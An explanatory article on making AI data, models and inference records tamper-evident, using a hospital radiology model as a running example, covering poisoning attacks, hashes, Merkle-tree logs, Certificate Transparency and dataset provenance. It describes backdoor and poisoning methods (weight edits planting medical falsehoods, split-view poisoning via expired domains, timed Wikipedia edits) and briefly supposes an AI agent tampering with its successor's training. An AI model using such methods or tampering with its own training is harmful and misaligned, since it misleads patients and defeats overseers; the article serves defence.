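# Tamper-evident data, models and inference records, and the idea of an artificial immune system for AI

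## What can be altered in an AI system, and what tamper-evidence means

In practice, an AI system is a collection of files: the data its developers trained it on, the weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), the software and settings around them, and the records of what people asked the system and what it answered. Anyone who can write to those files can change what the system does or the record of what it did. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use "integrity" to mean the absence of secret or unauthorised changes of this kind. A file or record is tamper-evident if people can detect such a change afterwards, whether or not anything was in place to prevent it.

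Cryptographers deal with tampering by keeping records that nobody can change unnoticed. Researchers on artificial immune systems, programs that borrow mechanisms from biological immunity, try to learn what a healthy system looks like and react to departures from it. Both approaches are relevant where a bad output can hurt someone. In November 2025, a working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 American healthcare organisations, listed model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

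### A hospital and its model

Suppose a hospital downloads an open model, one whose weights anybody may copy, from a public hub. It fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on its own chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. The model then drafts new reports, which the hospital stores. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same pipeline for text models and attributes it to medical privacy requirements, which favour models that a hospital can run on its own premises.

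Han and colleagues also showed what an attacker could do before the hospital fetches anything. Certain layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W turns an internal representation k of a subject into a representation v of what the model associates with it. They computed a change to W that made W·k produce a false value they chose, so that the model associated insulin, for example, with treating low blood sugar instead of high. They tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements while changing about 1.1% of the weights. The falsehoods persisted when questions were rephrased. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed the same, so a hospital that ran only general quality tests would probably not have noticed the change. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the method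 works on much larger ones.

Besides weights, a model download contains settings files and the templates that wrap a user's request before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through both. Publishers tend to treat them as ordinary code that anyone may adjust.

An attacker can also tamper with the hospital's own fine-tuning data, and may need to add only a few examples to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when GPT-3.5-Turbo was fine-tuned on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples, whether a backdoor took hold depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and little on their share of the whole. If this holds for images too, which that experiment did not test, a larger archive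 of scans would give the hospital little protection by itself. The trigger in an image can be small. On datasets that include chest X-rays, *BAPLe++* (2026) poisons 5% of the training images, using a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom-left corner together with faint noise.

Text is just as vulnerable to tampering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy and security for language models in healthcare, describes attackers who feed fabricated patient records into the HL7 and FHIR streams that hospital systems use to exchange data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into a training set, replacing or adding only 0.001% of the data, and harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

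Once the fine-tuned model is on the hospital's server, the crudest attack is to replace the approved file with a poisoned copy trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this more than about direct damage to the weights, because random damage makes a model visibly worse, while a carefully made substitute may show no such decline.

Finally, someone could tamper with the stored reports. They could delete the draft in which the model missed a tumour, or change the recorded model version to shift the blame to an older release. The model would work as before, but it would be harder to find out later what happened.

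### Who might do it

Outside attackers are the obvious suspects when an AI system is altered. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) takes 44 threat entities from the record of attacks on healthcare, maps their known techniques onto clinical AI, and concludes that the same techniques would reach it. Because this mapping only compares catalogues of techniques, it shows that these entities have an opportunity to attack clinical AI, but not that any of them has poisoned a hospital's model.

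Motive is harder to judge. Banerjee and Aarne, who focus on national security and the most advanced models, put nation-states first and leave financially motivated criminals off their main list of attackers because, they argue, ransomware and theft pay better than poisoning. That exclusion may be premature for a hospital. Han and colleagues suggest the example of a drug company that wants a model to recommend its product, which would profit from the extra sales.

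Insiders can poison fine-tuning data more easily than outsiders, because the data is mostly private and an attacker usually needs legitimate access to it. The contractor who sorts the hospital's scans already has that access.

The operator, here the hospital itself, may also alter records. After a missed diagnosis and a lawsuit it has a reason to do so, and it owns the server that stores them. Banerjee and Aarne similarly point out that executives at AI companies can often override the security controls that apply to everyone else. A log that only the operator keeps is weak evidence against the operator, however well it is protected from outsiders.

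The remaining candidate is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself and may have permission to write to files. An agent that manages the hospital's archive could corrupt a report by mistake, or because someone hid instructions in a document it read. It could also do so to pursue aims its developers never intended. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an agent that tampers with the training of its own successor. Whatever the cause, somebody can detect the change by checking the file against a reference, as long as the agent cannot also write to that reference.

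### Four questions

People who ask whether they can trust a model tend to combine four questions that each need a different kind of evidence: whether the model has changed, who made it, how it was made, and whether it is any good.

The basic tool for checking whether a file has changed is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With a sound hash function, finding two files that give the same string is infeasible. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello", which differs in a single byte, gives 64 that begin 185f8db3. If a hospital records the hash of its model in March and computes it again in June, a change to even one weight among billions will produce a different hash. The hospital can also combine the hashes of a million scans into a single hash, using a structure called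 a Merkle tree.

The comparison needs the right reference, and one that the attacker could not replace. Han and colleagues propose checking weights against a hash from the official hub. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the hub's hash will no longer match the deployed file and the hospital must record its own. If the file was already poisoned when the hospital recorded its hash, the poisoned file will pass the check.

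A tamper-resistant system makes alteration difficult, for instance with access controls or drives that accept each piece of data only once. A tamper-proof system would make alteration impossible, and EPFL warns in its definition of the field that no single solution deserves that name. A tamper-evident system only makes alteration detectable. The seal on a medicine bottle does not stop a poisoner, but it shows that somebody opened the cap, provided the patient looks. Similarly, a file's hash reveals a change only if someone recomputes it.

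A digital signature helps establish who made a file. It is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for that file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In practice, the signer signs the file's hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) applies signatures to datasets as well as models, and uses graphics processors because ordinary checking is slow for files this large. A valid signature on the hospital's download ties it to the publisher's key. It doesn't rule out that a thief has the key, and it covers only what the publisher signed. In the attack from *Conjunctive Poisoning*, someone edits the unsigned templates alongside the weights, and the signature on the weights remains valid.

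Answering *How was it made?* requires provenance, a record of where an artefact came from and which steps produced it. For the hospital, that means the base model, the list of scans, the training settings and the people who approved the result. Such a record answers only part of the question, because whoever writes it can leave things out. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current approaches also have no efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Even if the hospital hashes every scan and signs the final weights, it still lacks proof that the scans produced those weights.

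*Is it any good?* None of these tools measures quality. A wrong report stays wrong after someone hashes and signs it, and a publisher can sign a poisoned model in good faith. The hospital needs tests and clinical judgement for that, and the results of Han and colleagues show how a narrow falsehood can pass general tests.

### Commitments, attestation and proofs

Three more tools extend what hashes and signatures can do.

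A commitment is a published value that binds its maker to some data without revealing it yet. Suppose the hospital wants to show later that it fixed its list of test scans before it saw the model's results. It hashes the list together with a long random string, publishes the hash, and later reveals the list and the string. The random string keeps easily guessed data hidden. Without it, if the data were only "fracture" or "no fracture", anyone could hash both and see which one matched.

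In attestation, a chip hashes the code and data it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This often happens inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated even from the machine's owner. A patient's lawyer could then check that a hospital was running the approved model without having to trust the hospital, though she would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

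A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Suppose a vendor has published a commitment to its model's weights and claims that the model turned scan x into report y. The vendor can prove that weights matching the commitment produce y from x, without showing the weights to the checker. This requires no special hardware. The proof shows only that the computation was correct, so a report with a wrong diagnosis still passes if the model produced it.

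### Why running it again may not give the same answer

A simpler way to check a stored report is to run the same model on the same scan again and compare the two reports. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The operator can switch to greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, but the text often still differs between runs. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the random choice of tokens, not the underlying arithmetic.

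Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of significant digits, so each addition needs rounding and the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's outputs depend on enormous numbers of long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) may split one sum among many cores.

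Researchers disagree about what determines the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same GPU, gives the same bits every time, and that the result of an ordinary language model run doesn't depend on which core finishes first. It attributes the variation to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A busy server forms larger batches, for which the software may choose different kernels (the small GPU programs that do the multiplying and adding) or divide the sums differently. So a patient's report can depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment.

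The laboratory's experiment supports this account. It sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the default.

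Hardware differences also cause variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With the 32-bit format FP32, its accuracy did not vary. At one point where two runs diverged, the two most likely tokens in one run had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, close enough for a rounding error to swap them. After such a swap, every later token builds on a different word.

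Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, name healthcare among the industries that must be able to replay a model's exact response for an audit. They made the order of additions depend only on the dimensions of the matrices, and got identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU from the linear layers, where most of the computation happens. They left attention and some other parts of the model unchanged, so their design does not guarantee identical output from a whole model. They also found a cause of divergence unrelated to rounding. One model's template inserts the current date into the prompt, and in tests that ran past midnight this alone changed how often answers diverged by up to 37.6%. A hospital that wants to replay a report therefore has to store the complete prompt as the model received it.

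An auditor who recomputes a report and gets different words therefore cannot conclude that someone tampered with it. She can tolerate small differences, but then she may miss an attacker's changes if they are small enough.

### Where an immune system comes in

All the checks so far compare something with a reference. The hospital would also like a warning when every file is intact but the model behaves oddly, perhaps because a scan contains a trigger. For this, researchers borrow from immunology. The body's immune system broadly tolerates its own cells and attacks what is foreign, and a software version likewise needs a definition of "self", the normal state or behaviour of whatever it guards. It can learn this by observation, but if an attack began before the observation did, it may learn to treat the effects as normal. A trusted record of the proper state can also define "self", such as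 the hash of the approved weights or logs from a period that someone has examined. Such a record is a more reliable starting point, but it covers only what someone thought to record and helps only if the approved state was sound.

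## Append-only logs and how they expose rewriting

The hospital needs to keep its reference hashes, approvals and other records where nobody can replace them unnoticed. The usual choice is an append-only log, a list that people may add to but not edit. Because software alone cannot stop a server's owner from editing a list stored on it, cryptographers arrange the entries so that other people can detect an edit.

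### Chaining the entries

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a digital counterpart to the bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add an invention later. Clients send a time-stamping service only a hash of each document, and the service includes information from the previous certificate in each new one it signs. A service that instead kept a dated copy of every document would see everyone's secrets and could agree with a client on a false date.

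Without the dates and client numbers, this is a hash chain. If X₄ is the fourth entry, C₃ is the chain's value after three entries, and ‖ joins two strings, then the next value is C₄ = H(C₃ ‖ X₄), where H is the hash function. If someone later alters X₂, C₂ changes, and so does every later value, because each is computed from the one before it. Anyone who wrote down the old C₄ can recompute the chain and see that the values differ. The forger could avoid this only by finding a different input with the same hash.

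The chain also fixes the order of entries. The service cannot back-date a document, because other clients already hold the certificates issued after the earlier date, and those certificates contain no trace of the document. It cannot post-date one either, because the certificate would have to include material from requests that have not yet arrived. The only remaining way to cheat that Haber and Stornetta found is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that whoever checks it gives up. They also point out that a time-stamp only shows that a document existed by a certain date, and its author may have written it years earlier.

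### From a chain to a tree

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is expensive, because the checker needs everything between that entry and the latest value. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put this at 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. A Merkle tree avoids most of that work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one value remains. With eight entries it looks like this:

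```
                      R8
             /                  \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of entry 1, h12 is H(h1 ‖ h2), and R8, the root, depends on all eight entries. (Real logs also put one marker in front of entries and another in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

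Suppose an auditor holds R8 and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof made up of the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes entry 3 to get h3, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, hashes h12 and h34 together to get h1234, and then hashes h1234 and h5678 together. If the result equals R8, entry 3 is in the log at that position, and she has confirmed this without seeing the other seven entries.

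A consistency proof shows whether an older log is still intact inside a newer one. Suppose the auditor recorded the root when the log had six entries, R6 = H(h1234 ‖ h56). Once the log has eight entries, the operator sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She hashes h1234 and h56 together and checks that the result is R6. Then she hashes h56 and h78 together to get h5678, hashes h1234 and h5678 together, and checks that the result is R8. The same h1234 and h56 went into both roots, so the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, he could not feasibly find three hashes that pass both checks.

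Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, therefore needs 30 hashes per proof, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash.

### A log whose operator may cheat

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes an operator who might log something today and want to remove it tomorrow. Crosby and Wallach design for this kind of operator and never trust it. In their model, a client sends an event and receives a signed root covering everything logged so far, which the client must immediately pass on to auditors. After that, even a client who conspires with the operator cannot withdraw the event unnoticed. The auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, keep requesting inclusion and consistency proofs.

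The log exposes tampering only if someone makes those requests. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper freely with the events that root covers. But auditors don't have to check every root. If they check a random 1%, an operator who tampers with events under 500 different roots has about a 0.7% chance of escaping every check.

The prototype ran on one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor. Crosby and Wallach tested it by replaying four million real events from their department's servers 20 times.

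| Task | Rate per second | Size of each proof |
|---|---|---|
| Add an event and sign the new root | 1,750 | – |
| Add an event, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 | – |
| Inclusion proof for one of the last 5 million events | 8,600 | 2,400 bytes |
| Inclusion proof for an event anywhere in the log | 32 | 3,100 bytes |
| Consistency proof | 10,500 to 18,000 | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |

Signing took 83% of the processor time when adding events. The drop to 32 proofs a second came from reading the disk, since the whole log no longer fitted in memory. The department's servers had produced only about ten events a second, so the prototype had capacity to spare. Storage was a larger burden, as the tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the 14.0 GB of events. Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have since found collisions, so anyone building such a log now would choose a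 stronger one.

Their tree also allows some deletion, which a hospital needs if it must erase records after a fixed period. Clients label each event when they log it, and the tree carries the labels upwards along with the hashes. The operator can then drop whole branches that contain nothing it has to keep, and an auditor can check from the remaining labels that it deleted nothing else. Crosby and Wallach removed 98% of the events from the four-million-event log.

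### After someone steals the key

The hospital may also worry that an intruder will take over a server that had been working correctly and get the key that authenticates its log. Forward integrity means that entries written before the break-in stay protected even then. Bellare and Yee (2001), who first defined the property in 1997, apply it to access logs using message authentication codes, which are short tags similar to signatures, except that the same secret key makes and checks them.

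A server can protect earlier log entries by replacing its key after each one. It tags entry 1 with key K₁, computes K₂ = H(K₁), erases K₁, and tags entry 2 with K₂. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds only K₅₀₀. She can use it to forge entry 500 and everything after it, but she cannot reverse the hash function to get K₄₉₉. Ma and Tsudik write in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that nothing can protect the later entries unless a trusted remote server or special hardware helps renew the keys.

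In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey combined such keys with a hash chain. A trusted server elsewhere holds the first key, so it can compute all the others. Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in this design. One is that an intruder can cut off the end of the log, where traces of the break-in are likely to be. The remaining tags are still valid, and the trusted server has no record of how many entries to expect.

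The intruder can also exploit a shortcut in the checking. A verifier who wants a quick answer sends the trusted server only the last chain value and its tag. The intruder can rewrite old entries that the server has not yet received, recompute the chain and tag the final value with the key she stole. The quick check then passes, and the server detects the fraud only when it receives the full log and checks the old tags one by one. To prevent this, Ma and Tsudik propose folding all the tags into a single running value and erasing the separate ones, so that an intruder lacks the tags needed to reconstruct the value for a shorter log.

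Logging software also has to keep up with a busy machine. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) report a system that loses almost no data. They also report that a variant, Nitro-R, lowers the overhead further by reducing the log inside the operating system's kernel.

### The attacks that remain

None of these designs can detect a false entry or an omitted event, because they only reveal changes made to entries after they are logged. If somebody at the hospital logs that a radiologist approved a model she never saw, the tree will preserve that statement like any other entry. If nobody logs a report the model drafted, the report has no hash, so the tree shows no gap. To catch a lie or an omission, an investigator needs evidence from outside the log, such as a second record that someone else kept.

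Three other attacks do involve rewriting, and outsiders can catch them if they hold the right information.

**Cutting off the end.** The operator of a modern log regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and usually the time. If a patient's lawyer has a signed head for 1,000 entries and the hospital later produces a log of 990, she can prove that ten are missing. This protects her only up to the latest head that somebody outside the hospital has kept. If the hospital publishes heads once an hour, it can still drop the last hour's entries undetected.

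If nobody else has seen the log, its operator can change an old entry, recompute every hash and sign a new head with a valid key. At 38,000 events a second, the fastest rate Crosby and Wallach measured for adding events, one core could rebuild their 80-million-event log in about 35 minutes.

Outside anchoring solves this by putting a root where the operator cannot alter it. The company Surety has run a hash chain since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the chain's then-current hash in the New York Times. Surety cannot alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* lists the reliable availability of certain hash values among the things their scheme's security depends on.

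An operator can equivocate by showing one version of a log to the hospital's auditor and another to the patient's lawyer. Each version can be internally consistent, so neither person will notice anything wrong on her own. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* calls this kind of fork an unavoidable issue in such a setting. The two people can expose it by comparing the log heads they received. If two heads have the same number of entries but different roots, and the operator signed both, anyone can verify that the operator cheated.

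Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors share signed roots with each other, but that works only if they do it. Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last head it signed and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Clients then reject any head without enough countersignatures. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, two conflicting heads would need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

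In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed a related idea as an alternative to the chain. The document's own hash selects the clients who must sign and date it, so a forger cannot choose her accomplices. If half of all clients were corrupt and the scheme required 100 signatures, she would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ documents on average to find one whose hash selected only accomplices.

### Certificate Transparency

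The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency (CT), which helps detect wrongly issued web certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to the bank's domain. A careless or compromised authority could issue a certificate for the bank to somebody else. CT makes authorities submit certificates to public logs, where domain owners can look for ones they never requested. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) counts more than a dozen log services. Certificate authorities, including Let's Encrypt, run most of them.

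A log returns a signed promise to include each certificate submitted to it. Browsers such as Chrome refuse certificates that arrive without such promises, so a certificate that an authority issues in secret is of little use to an attacker. The browser, rather than the log, provides this protection, which works because a certificate has to pass through a browser before it can do harm. A hospital's archive has no similar check for unlogged records unless somebody builds one.

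CT has caught real failures. In September 2015, Google noticed in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority then owned by Symantec, had issued it during a test. Symantec first admitted to 23 such test certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec reported a further 164, as well as 2,458 for unregistered domains. The logs recorded the certificates correctly but did not prevent their issue, and the problem came to light because Google was checking the logs for its own domain.

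The tree has also exposed a fault in a log. In 2021 one wrong bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log made its entries inconsistent with its signed root, and DigiCert stopped adding certificates to it. A hardware error probably caused the fault, but an auditor looking only at the hashes could not have told it apart from tampering.

People disagree about what such a log should cost. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt as saying its annual costs are "approaching seven figures", and objects that 20 TB of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's published price. It argues that the total should stay below $200,000 even with large servers and several copies. MerkleMap has an interest in the argument because it reads the logs for its own business and opposes the newer format. In *The Sunlight CT log*, Valsorda (2023) proposed a design that would cost 2–10% as much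 as existing logs. He says his company now runs a log of this type on a single server for $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth.

The savings come from publishing the log as ordinary files, whereas an older CT log looks up each proof in a database. Valsorda's design divides the tree into blocks of hashes, called tiles, and stores them in these files. A full tile never changes, so any web cache can serve copies. In the usual format, a tile contains 256 hashes, enough for eight levels of the tree. In a log of a billion entries, a reader fetches about four tiles and picks out the 30 hashes needed for an inclusion proof. The design also removes the delay that older logs allowed between promising to include a certificate and including it.

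Tiled logs have since replaced the older kind at Let's Encrypt. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that the organisation would stop writing to its old RFC 6962 logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. In November 2025 DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, wrote that Chrome's CT team was increasingly comfortable dropping its requirement for at least one log of the old type. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only two tiled logs, Sycamore and Willow, for production use.

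### Rekor, a log for software signatures

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log of software signatures called Rekor. A developer who watches the log can notice a signature made with her stolen key. Publishers can also enter signatures on AI models there.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version of the log in October 2025. The new version uses tiles and collects requests into batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for her entry to be added to the tree. The log then returns an inclusion proof, which she should store with the software because version 2 no longer looks up individual proofs on request. It also leaves time-stamps to a separate service. The announcement said built-in witnessing would come "soon", and Sigstore's *Releases* lists it in version 2.0.1, dated 10 November. Witnessing protects users only if their programs require the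 countersignatures.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Sigstore (2026) still planned to make version 2 the default within months, but it has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to signing programs, and the coming move to signatures that can withstand quantum computers will require more, so Sigstore may prefer to disrupt its users only once. Projects can still opt in to version 2, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one, AICR, that uses it by default.

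A flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, shows how a faulty checking program can undermine a sound log. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22703* explains that Cosign would accept a crafted bundle containing a genuine Rekor entry for a different piece of software. An attacker with a stolen key could sign malicious software without leaving a matching entry for the key's owner to find. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw, which OSV published as *GO-2026-4309* on 13 January 2026. The same mistake is possible in any system that checks that an entry is in the log but not that it belongs to the item being verified.

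### When a blockchain adds something

A blockchain is also a chain of hashes, and the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites Haber and Stornetta's work. But while a log has one operator who decides what comes next and whom others watch, a public blockchain has a large and changing group of computers that use a protocol to agree on a single order of entries. Anyone can join the group without permission.

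That agreement is valuable when entries can conflict and only one can be accepted. If a person tries to spend the same coin twice, the network has to settle on one of the payments. A blockchain can also help when the parties cannot agree on an operator or a list of witnesses. Most records about AI systems are simpler. Approving one model version does not conflict with approving another, and a hospital, its insurer and a regulator could probably agree on a few witnesses.

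A public blockchain can still anchor such a log, as the newspaper does for Surety. The hospital would publish one tree head a day, a single hash that covers every entry up to then. It should keep the records themselves off the chain, since it could never delete a patient's data from there. A private blockchain is weaker. If all the computers that run it belong to the hospital or its contractor, the two can rebuild the chain together, and a patient's lawyer is no better off than with an ordinary log that only the hospital has seen.

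## Recording where training data came from and whether it changed

A log can preserve a dataset's hash for years, but someone first has to compute that hash from the right data. The hospital can easily do this for its own scans because the files are on its own server. It was harder for the developers of the open model the hospital downloaded, who probably trained it on text and images from public websites, whose owners can change the content at any time.

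### Datasets that contain only addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. Maintainers leave out the images because distributing copies could breach copyright or people's privacy, and because the files are too large, at several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B. Anyone who wants to train a model on such a dataset downloads the images from the listed addresses, usually with a ready-made program.

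By then the images may have changed. In split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces an image after the maintainers have listed its address, so that later downloaders get something the maintainers never saw. She can do this without breaking into a website, because domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anybody can take over the name and serve new files from the old addresses. She cannot edit the captions, which are stored in the list, so she looks for expired domains that hosted images with captions that suit her purpose.

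Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, searched ten datasets for expired domains. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

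Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains from each and logging the requests. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They served no images to these visitors and tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M, where altering 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks and found none. In CC3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original images, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

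### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can also poison pages that she controls for only a few minutes. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, these snapshots were taken on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false edit that is on the page when it is copied stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later.

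The attacker has to predict when an article will be copied. Copying took nearly a day, but the software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. If one run began at midnight and reached an article at 9:40, the attacker could expect a run beginning at 1:00 to reach it at about 10:40. Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually right to within half an hour. Using this result and data on how fast volunteers had undone past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison.

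Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and their estimate ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who edited thousands of pages at once. Still, even a small fraction of that 6.5% would be thousands of articles.

### Hashing every item

Maintainers can stop split-view poisoning with four steps:

1. When they collect an image, they compute its SHA-256 hash.
2. They publish the hash in the list, next to the address and the caption.
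3. The downloading program fetches the image and hashes what it receives.
4. If the two hashes differ, the program discards the image.

An attacker who buys the domain can replace the image, but she cannot feasibly make the replacement match the published hash. The list of addresses and hashes also needs protection, because images are checked against it. An intruder on the maintainers' website could replace an address and its hash together, and dishonest maintainers could give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the lists in a public log, similar to Certificate Transparency.

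After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets gained SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no hashes when the team revised it. Hashes also help only if the download software checks them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

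The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images that CC3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who discards every mismatch therefore loses 1.8 million available images and keeps a third of the original dataset. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode images, and any of these changes the hash. Nearly all of the changes were probably harmless, since the search for attackers in the same dataset found only advertisements.

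A check based on perceptual hashes would accept resized images, because pictures that look similar have similar perceptual hashes. COYO-700M's maintainers publish these hashes. But they offer little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Maintainers could also store and distribute the images themselves, but this would bring back the costs and legal problems that led them to publish lists instead.

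Item hashes don't protect against the Wikipedia attack, because anyone who hashes the snapshot also hashes the false edit. Wikipedia could instead make the attacker keep her edit in place for longer. If it copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, volunteers would catch badly timed edits on about 90% of the articles, since they take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Neither remedy would stop an edit so subtle that no volunteer notices it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

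### Keeping a history of the dataset

Developers rarely train on data exactly as they collected it. Suppose the hospital starts with 50,000 scans, removes the blurred ones and crops the rest. For each step, it can record hashes of the input data, the program and its settings, and the output data, and the person responsible signs the record. If a contractor slips in 200 extra scans between the two steps, the input hash for the second step will not match the output hash from the first. An auditor who has the original scans can also rerun the filter and compare the result, provided the program gives the same output every time.

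*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends records of this kind. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States covers hospitals. Under the guidance, whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. A lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, should get a new entry in a signed, append-only database. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the data.

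NSA and its partners adopt the item hashes to defend against split-view poisoning, and also ask maintainers to download their own lists again periodically. Their advice for general web crawls is more limited, because there is no approved version of the web to hash. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. They advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data not to use it until there is a way to establish trust in it.

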